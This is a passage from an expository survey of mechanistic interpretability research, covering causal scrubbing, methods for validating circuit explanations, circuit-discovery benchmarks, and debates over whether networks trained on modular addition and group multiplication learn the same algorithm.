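for every base b and source s. Real networks seldom manage this for every pair, so researchers report the share of pairs that do, called interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats it as a measure of how good an approximation the program is. An accuracy below 100% leaves open whether the program is right about some inputs and wrong about others, or slightly off everywhere.

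*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) addresses that problem using the same task. The experimenters trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They wrote five candidate programs for what a layer might hold: the three numbers kept separate, one of the three possible pairs already added, or the finished sum. They scored each candidate at each layer, because no single candidate describes a network that passes through several of these stages.

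### Scrubbing a parenthesis checker

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test all the claims in an explanation together. The explanation must list which components matter and which feature of the input each one passes on. If a component passes on only that feature, replacing its activation with one from another input that shares the feature should not hurt the network's performance. The algorithm works backwards from the output. For each important component it draws a random input that shares the claimed feature, and for everything else it draws any random input. The researchers then measure the network's loss with the activations from these inputs substituted in.

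The test case was a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It was right on 99.99% of random strings. Earlier analysis had suggested that it makes two checks. The count test requires the string to start with "(" and to have as many "(" as ")". The horizon test requires that, reading from the right, "(" never outnumbers ")". A string is balanced exactly when it passes both. According to the hypothesis, one head in the second layer and one in the third output the result of the count test, while the other head in the third layer outputs the result of the horizon test.

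For the balanced string `(())`, scrubbing could give the count heads the string `())(`, which passes the count test but fails the horizon test, and give the horizon head `()))`, which fails the count test but passes the horizon test. All other contributions to the output would come from random strings. None of these strings needs to be balanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network will still answer "balanced".

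The score is the share of the loss recovered,

1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (loss with the network's outputs shuffled among the inputs).

The original loss was 0.0003 and the shuffled loss 4.30.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The roles of the three heads, with a count test that ignores the first symbol | 88% |
| The roles of the three heads, with the full count test | 93% |
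| The same, plus where the count heads get their information | 88% |
| The same as the 93% version, plus where the horizon head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

More specific claims permit more swaps, so their mistakes are more likely to show. The full explanation recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always gave that probability would have a lower loss, 0.57. The percentage is still high because the original network is so confident that shuffling its outputs produces a very large loss. One of the researchers defended the explanation, expecting that just rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would bring its loss well below that of the constant guess.

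The researchers also could not tell from the 88% in the first row that their explanation was missing a condition. They discovered the gap only when they added the condition and the score rose. Scores could also rise for bad reasons. In one version of the horizon claim, they split the head's input into several terms and drew each from a different string. This more specific claim should have scored no higher, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the mixing had weakened signals that their explanation did not account for. One of the developers later admitted to being confused about what such percentages mean.

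Comparing scores was still useful. The same researchers tested the simple account of induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence it has seen before, in a two-layer network. That account recovered only 35%, but it recovered 86% after they added several pathways it had left out.

Geiger (2025) describes activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis all in terms of causal abstraction. But *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that causal scrubbing, Geiger's method and a third approach each accept some hypotheses that another rejects. One difference is that causal scrubbing only checks whether the network still performs well after a swap, without comparing the network's answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.

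### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods judge an explanation by final outputs and leave its intermediate steps largely unchecked. They cut the network and the proposed program into the same number of steps. For each step they need a function α that reads the program's symbols out of the activations, as a probe does, and a function γ that writes symbols back as activations. A valid explanation must then pass four tests, which they call axioms:

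| | The program runs from the input up to this step | The program runs only this step, starting from the network's own state |
|---|---|---|
| The program's state matches what α reads from the network | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| The network's final answer survives when γ writes in the program's result | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Running the program from the input matters because small errors can build up over several steps. Prefix equivalence, for instance, requires that

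Pr[ α_i(the network's first i steps on x) = the program's first i steps on x ] ≥ 1 − ε

for every step i, where ε is the error rate that the researcher is willing to report.

They tried this on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the task is to say whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. They generated random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and labelled them with Z3, a general-purpose solver. The trained transformer was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

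The model's first layer gathers the two halves of each clause into one position. The second layer comes close to checking every assignment by brute force. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, and 34 hidden units respond when particular assignments satisfy the formula. If any one of these units is strongly active, the model answers "satisfiable". As with parity, the labels would be the same whatever method the solver used.

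The accounts differ in what they say the hidden units compute. In the simpler one, each unit responds if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. But for some units, a satisfying assignment can lower the activation, so the researchers also fitted decision trees, which can express any combination of assignments. The error rates below are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
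|---|---|---|
| Formulas on which the account is wrong about at least one hidden unit | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas on which the account gives a different final answer from the network | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Comparing only the answers would favour the simple lists, although the decision trees describe the units much better. Neither description of the units is close to exact.

The results also depend on α and γ. The first layer matched the program perfectly if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" counted as the same clause, but the error rate was about 85% if the order had to match. To replace the hidden layer, Palumbo and colleagues gave each active unit a value of 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they used to read the layer. Without this higher value, the replacement changed the network's answer on up to 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists.

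They then checked Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition. The published evidence for it had covered each step separately, but not how errors might accumulate. The explanation passed with no mismatches, but for the middle step they counted two states as equal whenever both led to the same later results. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate was 1. So the explanation accounts for everything in that step that affects the answer, but it doesn't reproduce the step's numbers.

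### Networks with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained network, so nobody can check whether a test favours it. One solution is to test on networks built to contain a known circuit. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns a program into transformer weights, as ALTA does. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues (2024), supplies "semi-synthetic" transformers, which get their weights from training but contain a specified circuit. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the basic technique, which makes interchange interventions during training and penalises the network whenever its answer differs from the program's. InterpBench uses a stricter version that also penalises the network when components outside the circuit affect its answer.

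Geng and colleagues ran each of four automatic discovery methods 30 times on each of ten InterpBench networks, and made every circuit the same size as the planted one. ACDC removes connections one at a time, using patching to test which ones matter. EAP estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by combining gradients from several points between two inputs. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The researchers then measured agreement, the share of new inputs on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full network while the connections outside the circuit carry activations from other inputs.

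| Circuit | Agreement with the full network (range of averages over the ten networks) |
|---|---|
| The planted circuit | 97.3–100% |
| EAP | 25.8–99.7% |
| EAP-IG | 99.7–100% |
| ACDC | 96.6–99.4% |
| Edge-SP | 93.9–almost 100% |

EAP failed badly on two networks, averaging 26% and 59%, but was above 95% on the other eight. More surprisingly, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the network's behaviour better than the planted circuit on nine networks and equally well on the tenth. On nine of the ten networks, its 30 runs produced 30 different circuits, and at most one of those can be identical to the planted circuit. Near-perfect agreement with the network's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the mechanism.

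Some of this variety may be harmless. InterpBench specifies which components belong to a circuit, and Geng and colleagues converted this into connections by keeping every outgoing connection of each component. In one network, 30 listed connections became 587. Two circuits of that size can differ in many connections that carry nothing important.

### Choosing between two circuits

With 30 candidates, a researcher would normally choose the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues asked how often that choice is wrong. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness had the lower agreement. They computed faithfulness on 100 inputs, using resampling, mean or zero ablation. They measured agreement on 100 other inputs, always using resampling ablation.

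So that the first tests would not depend on discovery methods, they made their own candidates by replacing some parts of a reference circuit with parts outside it. The references were the ten planted circuits and four that researchers had published for pretrained language models. Three of the published circuits are from GPT-2 small: one chooses the right name to complete a sentence, one chooses a later year and one spells an acronym. The fourth completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs.

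The table gives the share of misranked pairs for four of the fourteen tasks. The last column gives the average agreement lost, in percentage points, by choosing the better-scoring circuit in the pairs that zero ablation misranked.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Agreement lost (zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 15.0 |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 25.5 |
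| InterpBench network 93 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 70.1% | 54.9 |
| InterpBench network 111 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 70.2% | 4.5 |

On three of these tasks, the score under zero ablation misranked more than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. But no kind of ablation was the worst on every task, since mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation on the name task.

They then compared the circuits that the four discovery methods had found in the pretrained models. Even under resampling, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Across all four methods, the rate was similar whether faithfulness was measured by KL divergence (18.0%), difference in logits (16.4%) or difference in probabilities (17.6%).

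Most of these mistakes are small. The median loss in agreement was 0.67 percentage points, and the loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs. Each of the 100 inputs was run with three different replacements, so for a task with one answer per input, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. With gaps this small, some of the misrankings may come from the choice of test inputs. EAP-IG has the highest rate of misranking partly because its circuits differ so little in quality. The rates for resampling therefore make the mistakes seem more serious than they are. Under zero ablation, the methods' overall rate was 41.2%, and the loss was at least five points in almost a quarter of the misranked pairs.

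### Circuits in an altered environment

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and ablation changes that input. Suppose a hidden unit responds only when its input is above 5, and a component outside the circuit always adds about 4. Zero ablation removes the 4, and the unit stops responding to inputs that would normally activate it. A rival circuit without this unit is unaffected and may score better, even if it leaves out an important part of the computation. Resampling would preserve the 4, but it can feed the circuit information about the wrong input, such as a name from a different sentence.

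To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs, of which 53 contained two discovered circuits and 47 contained a discovered circuit and the reference circuit. The circuits in each pair differed in agreement by at least half a percentage point and were misranked on both sets of inputs. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the connections outside them to their values in the full network on the same input. They grouped these connections by the component that receives them and restored randomly chosen groups, with ten attempts at each of five levels from 80% to 5% of the groups. They counted a repair only if the same selection ranked the better circuit higher on both sets of inputs.

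They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that resampling had misranked. In 60 cases a selection at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the wrong rankings, since nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence about how much they contribute, because each pair had up to 50 attempts and there were no matched random controls to show how often other changes to the same connections would have reversed the order. The restored values can also give a circuit information that it could never have computed itself. For that reason they present the repair as a diagnosis rather than a better score, and they do not resolve how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

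### A yardstick with the same flaw

Agreement is also measured under an intervention. When faithfulness uses resampling too, both measures place the circuit in the same kind of altered environment, so a misranking can't show that either measure is free of the distortion. The two then differ only in their test inputs and in what they count. Suppose the full network gives "odd" a probability of 51%. A circuit that gives it 49% has a KL divergence of less than 0.001 but gets the answer wrong, while a circuit that gives it 90% has a divergence of about 0.49 but gets the answer right. Faithfulness ranks the first circuit higher and agreement ranks the second higher, but it isn't obvious that the second is the better explanation.

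When faithfulness uses mean or zero ablation, a misranking is a disagreement between that ablation and resampling, and calling it a mistake assumes that resampling is more trustworthy. Geng and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the planted circuits all have an agreement above 97%, and that agreement generally falls as they exchange more of a circuit. But on network 111, one of the two with a misranking rate of 70%, circuits that have lost three quarters of the planted connections still agree with the full network 90% of the time, so agreement hardly distinguishes right circuits from wrong ones there. The published circuit for Python documentation has an agreement of only 34%, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits that do slightly better on average. The researchers accept that a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism, and claim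 only that the faithfulness score fails to pick the circuit that behaves better.

The result for Network 93 is harder to dismiss, because the right circuit was planted and so is known without relying on any measure. The planted circuit reproduces 99.9% of the network's answers, while 30 versions with three quarters of its connections exchanged reproduce 11% on average. Yet under zero ablation, all 30 had a higher faithfulness score than the planted circuit. Under resampling, no version with half or more of its parts exchanged scored higher than the reference circuit on any of the fourteen tasks.

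## Do networks trained on the same data learn the same algorithm?

Every test in the previous section evaluates an explanation of one trained network. The same architecture trained again from different random weights may be just as accurate but work differently. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits, so such differences are rare. If the hypothesis is true, a circuit found in one network is evidence about the data. Otherwise, the circuit also reflects the architecture and the initial weights, and researchers can't separate these influences by studying one network.

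Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they share only common principles, which each network may implement somewhat arbitrarily. Networks trained on modular addition contradict the strong version, since each random initialization leads to different key frequencies. Since 2023, researchers have debated whether these networks even share an algorithm.

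### Adding angles or adding vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. One had standard attention. Another had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add the vectors for the two numbers. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network adds angles, as in the Fourier algorithm, which they called the clock. They argued that the network with constant attention runs a different algorithm, which they called the pizza.

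The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 0 + 2, 11 + 3 and 8 + 6 all give 2, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Pairs that give 3 have midpoints on the line through 1:30 and 7:30. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying the line closest to the midpoint, which is the same as identifying the thin slice of the pizza that contains it.

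In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) ).

It points in the direction of half the required angle, so the network still has to double the angle. Absolute values can do this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. For a single frequency, the logits of the two algorithms are

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

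The extra factor in the pizza algorithm is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which makes the algorithm unreliable when two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite on the circle. On the dial, 4 + 10 gives 2 and 5 + 11 gives 4, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle left in its embedding, and 91.4% with three. The standard network needed only three circles to get every pair right.

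Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Let Q be the logit for an answer c, and let E_a and E_b be the embeddings of the two inputs. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average, over triples (a, b, c), of the cosine similarity between the gradients

∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b.

If the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, a small change to either has the same effect, and the similarity is 1. *Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit L of the correct answer:

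q = (average over d of the standard deviation of L among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation of L among all pairs).

It is near 0 if L depends mainly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts.

| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The researchers then trained networks whose attention was a mixture of learned and constant weights. Networks with a larger learned share tended to use the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm, and the change occurred at a higher learned share in wider networks.

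These results count against even the weak form of universality, because changing the attention layer seemed to change the algorithm. They were also incomplete. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the algorithms of these networks for later work.

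### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

A group based mainly at McGill University argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets you replace a sum with a large modulus by several sums with smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, you can add 40 and 61 modulo 91 as follows:

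| | 40 | 61 | Sum | Numbers below 91 with this remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 31, … |
| Remainder modulo 13 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10, 23, 36, 49, … |

The only number in both lists is 10, which is the answer.

With modulus 91, a wave of frequency 13 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 7, because cos(2π·13x/91) equals cos(2πx/7). A prime modulus such as 59 has no such frequencies, but a wave still groups the numbers roughly. At frequency 17, moving from x to x + 7 takes you twice round the circle and 1/59 of a turn further, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore neighbours on the circle, and a hidden unit responds almost equally to them. The McGill researchers call such a set an approximate coset. A ReLU unit whose wave peaks at 0 is active for 29 of the 59 numbers, so it only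 narrows down the answer, and the network combines several frequencies to single it out.

They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network adds up m equally strong waves with random frequencies, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 59 and eight for n = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the groups are exact. But they often learned just one such frequency alongside others that fit no exact grouping, and the units for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. This contradicted the researchers' initial expectation that networks would use the ordinary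 theorem when the modulus allows it.

This account is compatible with a real difference between clocks and pizzas, because its template does not specify how a network computes its waves, just as breadth-first search can run on different data structures. It is also easy to satisfy, because an approximate coset may have any length and, as noted in the proof that hidden units respond to approximate cosets, any unit with a sinusoidal response qualifies. The testable claim is that first-layer units respond to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. In networks with one to four layers they mostly did, and replacing first-layer units with ideal waves usually left the accuracy unchanged.

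The number of frequencies still depends on the architecture. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the available frequencies (29 for a modulus of 59). With a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer, they learn far fewer, and the researchers don't know why.

### A disc in the clock network

In December 2025, much the same group made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*: networks with standard and constant attention run the same algorithm, and the clock does not arise in practice. Their theorem concerns all the first-layer hidden units that share a frequency. Write θ_a for the angle wa and θ_b for wb, and suppose that each unit's input, before the ReLU, is

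cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ may differ from unit to unit. The theorem has two cases.

- **Disc.** If φ = ψ in every unit, the input equals (cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ. All the units then depend on the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of the sum of two points on a circle. Over all pairs, these sums fill a disc, as in the pizza.
- **Torus.** If φ and ψ vary independently, the units depend on four numbers: cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. Each pair is then a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and one for b. Adding the two circles' coordinates turns the torus into the disc.

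A clock would need cos(θ_a + θ_b) at this stage, which contains products of the inputs' sines and cosines. The sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no such products, so the theorem rules out the clock by assumption. The evidence against the clock therefore comes from measurements of the units.

The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In each, they took the units for one frequency and looked for the directions in which those units' inputs varied most. Two directions explained over 99% of the variance in both networks, and the inputs plotted along them formed a disc. The clock network's units were also most active when a was close to b, a pattern previously used to identify pizza networks.

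They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each unit most. With standard or constant attention, these peaks were mostly close to the line a = b, as matching phases would produce. The distributions of peaks for the two kinds of attention were a statistical distance of 0.034 apart, and each was at least 0.17 from the distribution for an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side. That MLP learned a representation shaped like a torus. In separate networks with up to three layers, the researchers counted the holes in each layer's representation (a disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two). With both kinds of attention, the first layer's representation was usually a disc.

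The MLP with the torus has no attention, yet it has the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues associated with the clock. To see why, suppose that hidden units square their inputs, as in the calculation by He and colleagues, and that each unit's output wave has phase φ + ψ. If φ = ψ in every unit, the sum over many units is proportional to cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)), which is close to the pizza formula. If φ and ψ are independent, the terms that produce the extra factor cancel, leaving cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the clock formula. The two measures thus depend on how φ and ψ are related, and a network can get the clock's scores without multiplication in an attention layer.

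### What is left of the 2023 account

The finding of circular embeddings is still supported, and so is the description of networks with constant attention, which add vectors and have the extra factor in their logits. The dispute is over whether standard attention produces a separate algorithm, in which attention multiplies and the MLP receives the angle of the sum. The published clock network doesn't fit that description, because its MLP receives a disc.

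The two kinds of attention still have measurably different effects. In the new experiments, the distance between them was 0.21 for average distance irrelevance but 0.77 for average gradient symmetricity. The second number is hard to reconcile with the McGill group's conclusion that the two kinds are very close under all metrics, although they overlap and neither measure always separates them. Some units in the standard networks also receive a wave in a + b as well as the separate waves, so the theorem's assumption does not hold exactly for them. The claim that "the clock does not arise" is therefore fair if it means that no whole layer of angle sums forms before the MLP, but too strong if it means that attention never multiplies, because two of the four heads in Nanda and colleagues' network do produce products.

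A disc at the MLP's input also doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, who had attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Zhong and colleagues defined the pizza algorithm by the pattern in the logits, whereas the McGill group defined both algorithms by the attention layer's output. Neither group has explained the networks without circular embeddings.

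### Permutations, cosets and representations

A similar dispute developed over a larger family of tasks. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59.

The six permutations of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form another group, S₃. The permutation 231 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product ab means "apply b, then a". If a = 213 and b = 231, then ab = 132 but ba = 321, so the order matters.

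A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S₃, the permutations that send 3 to itself form the subgroup {123, 213}. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying on the left gives the cosets {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}, which sort the permutations by where they send 3. Multiplying on the right gives {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {312, 321}, which sort them by which number they send to 3.

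A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If you label the corners of an equilateral triangle 1, 2 and 3, each permutation in S₃ becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. A simpler representation, the sign, assigns 1 to the rotations, including the identity, and −1 to the reflections. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller representations. The character of an element is the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the triangle representation, the character is 2 for the identity, −1 for the other two rotations and 0 for the three reflections.

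### Three accounts of the same networks

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks multiply group elements a and b by multiplying matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) that represent them. The embeddings supply these matrices, the hidden layer computes their product ρ(ab), and the logit for each candidate answer c is the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), called the character of abc⁻¹. In the two-dimensional representation of S₃, the correct c makes abc⁻¹ the identity and gets a logit of 2, while the five wrong candidates get −1 or 0. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

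The main test in "A Toy Model of Universality" was an MLP with one hidden layer, trained to compose elements of S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of two representations, the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. The characters of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the standard representation of the product, ρ(ab), from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups learned the same algorithm, but across 50 random initializations on S₅, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The paper interprets these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

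Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the S₅ set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that the input to a hidden unit from each of the two permutations takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To see how this can work in S₃, suppose a unit has to check whether ab sends 1 to 3. This happens exactly when b sends 1 to the same number that a sends to 3.

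| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from a, if a sends this number to 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Contribution from b, if b sends 1 to this number | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The contributions sum to zero if and only if the two numbers match. A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second unit with the opposite signs detects those cases. Both units output zero if ab sends 1 to 3, and one of them is active otherwise. Similar checks for the other combinations identify the product without matrix multiplication.

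Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of the hidden units in 228 networks trained on S₅ and S₆ showed some concentration on cosets, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the other units left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Flipping the sign of both inputs to the hidden layer changed nothing, but flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes each unit's coset check perfect, cut the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Apart from the one-dimensional sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices. They attributed the match between logits and characters to the network counting how many cosets ab and c share.

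In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both accounts describe individual units correctly but don't explain how the units work together. The coset account doesn't determine the values of the contributions or the output weights. The representation account doesn't explain what the ReLUs do.

The structure they found is a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation merely swap among themselves. For S₃, the three corners of the triangle form such a set. The circuit has one hidden unit for each ordered pair of corners (p, q), and for inputs x and y and a candidate answer z its weights are

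- from x: p · ρ(x)v
- from y: −v · ρ(y)q
- to z: −p · ρ(z)q

where v is a fixed vector shared by all the units. These weights come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because p · ρ(x)v depends only on which corner ρ(x) moves to p. In the table above, 2, 0 and −2 are the positions of the three corners, up to scale, when v is parallel to one side of the triangle. For the right answer, every unit that would lower its logit has an input of exactly zero. For a wrong answer, some of those units are normally active.

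This also explains why networks learn the standard four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than the other four-dimensional one, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation's smallest set has five vectors, so a circuit needs 25 units. The other representation's smallest set has ten vectors, so a circuit needs 100 of the 128 units in their network.

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They could use their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks trained on S₅. In many of the rest, some pairs of vectors were missing or v differed between units. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. Those interventions are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account.

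### Multiplication by adding exponents

*The Discrete-Log Clock* ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which are their exponents when written as powers of 3, and showed that modular multiplication fits universality. Before this reordering, multiplication had looked like another exception because its networks seemed to need every frequency. The experiment used the same architecture, training settings and modulus (113) as Nanda and colleagues.

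| | Numbers in ordinary order | Numbers in order of exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (0 = evenly spread, 1 = most concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | none | 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The same pattern appeared for ten primes between 59 and 113, and for about 80% of random starts at 113. These measurements show how closely representations and cosets can coincide, but not whether the networks add angles or vectors. For example, the wave at frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1 each time the exponent increases by one, so it separates even exponents from odd ones. It is therefore both a one-dimensional representation and an exact division into two cosets.

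This method needs a prime modulus and has to leave out zero. With a composite modulus, some nonzero numbers also have no inverse, so a network can't score candidates by the character of abc⁻¹. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that multiply modulo 165 and other numbers with no repeated prime factor. They sorted the inputs by the largest factor each shares with the modulus. Modulo 6, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}, and each is a small group with its own identity. In {2, 4} the identity is 4, since 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 6.

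They hypothesize that the network first determines which class the product belongs to, then uses that class's waves and inverses to select the answer. In the larger classes modulo 165, a minority of the frequencies accounted for over 94% of the embedding's energy, and the predicted logits explained a large part of the real ones. Except where they note otherwise, each result comes from a single random start, so the results show that a network can work this way but not how often networks do.

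### Facts and levels of description

Some of these disagreements are about facts. One is whether the MLP of a standard transformer receives the angle of the sum or the sum of two vectors, and measurements favour vectors for most units. Another is whether networks trained on S₅ multiply matrices, though the evidence conflicts less than it seems to. Chughtai and colleagues recovered ρ(ab) for the standard representation from the hidden layer almost exactly. But the logits are a linear function of the hidden units, so a linear probe can recover ρ(ab) from the hidden layer of any network whose logits contain the character of abc⁻¹. Finding ρ(ab) therefore can't show that the network multiplied two matrices. The values of the individual units are better evidence about the steps the network takes, and Wu and colleagues' circuit fits them without a separate stage of matrix multiplication.

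Other disagreements are about which level to describe. Cosets and representations are both real properties of the same weights. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties exactly when it comes from one of their sets of vectors, so the coset and representation accounts each gave half of a more specific description. The approximate Chinese Remainder account instead covers more networks by leaving out the details on which they differ, so it predicts less about any one of them. Universality can hold at that level even if the networks' circuits differ.

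The similarities between the networks seem to come from the rule behind the data. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses two-layer networks with squared activations, trained on the complete multiplication table of any finite group. It proves that, in an idealised version of training, each hidden unit ends up with a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate) with probability 1. The same holds for Swaroop's finding that a unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, which was largely true even of the networks that failed to generalise.

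Some of the differences, such as that between the disc and the torus, come from the architecture, and others come from the random initialization. For groups in which order doesn't matter, He, Wang and colleagues showed that representations compete within each unit just as frequencies do in modular addition, and that every non-trivial representation is equally likely to win. For other groups, *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the choice of representations as an open problem, and researchers still have to train a network to find out which ones it learns.

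## Does a network trained on a hidden process keep track of the hidden state?

In modular addition and group multiplication, the input contains everything that determines the answer. In many other processes, what comes next depends on a variable that never appears in the data. The standard mathematical description of such a process is a hidden Markov model. At each step, the process stays in its current hidden state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. It then emits an observable symbol with probabilities that depend on its state.

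Take a process with two states, A and B. At each step it keeps its state with probability 0.9, then emits that state's own letter ("a" or "b") with probability 0.8 and the other letter with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with even odds and receives an "a" should give state A a probability of 0.80. Before the next letter arrives the process may switch, so the probability drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "a" raises it to

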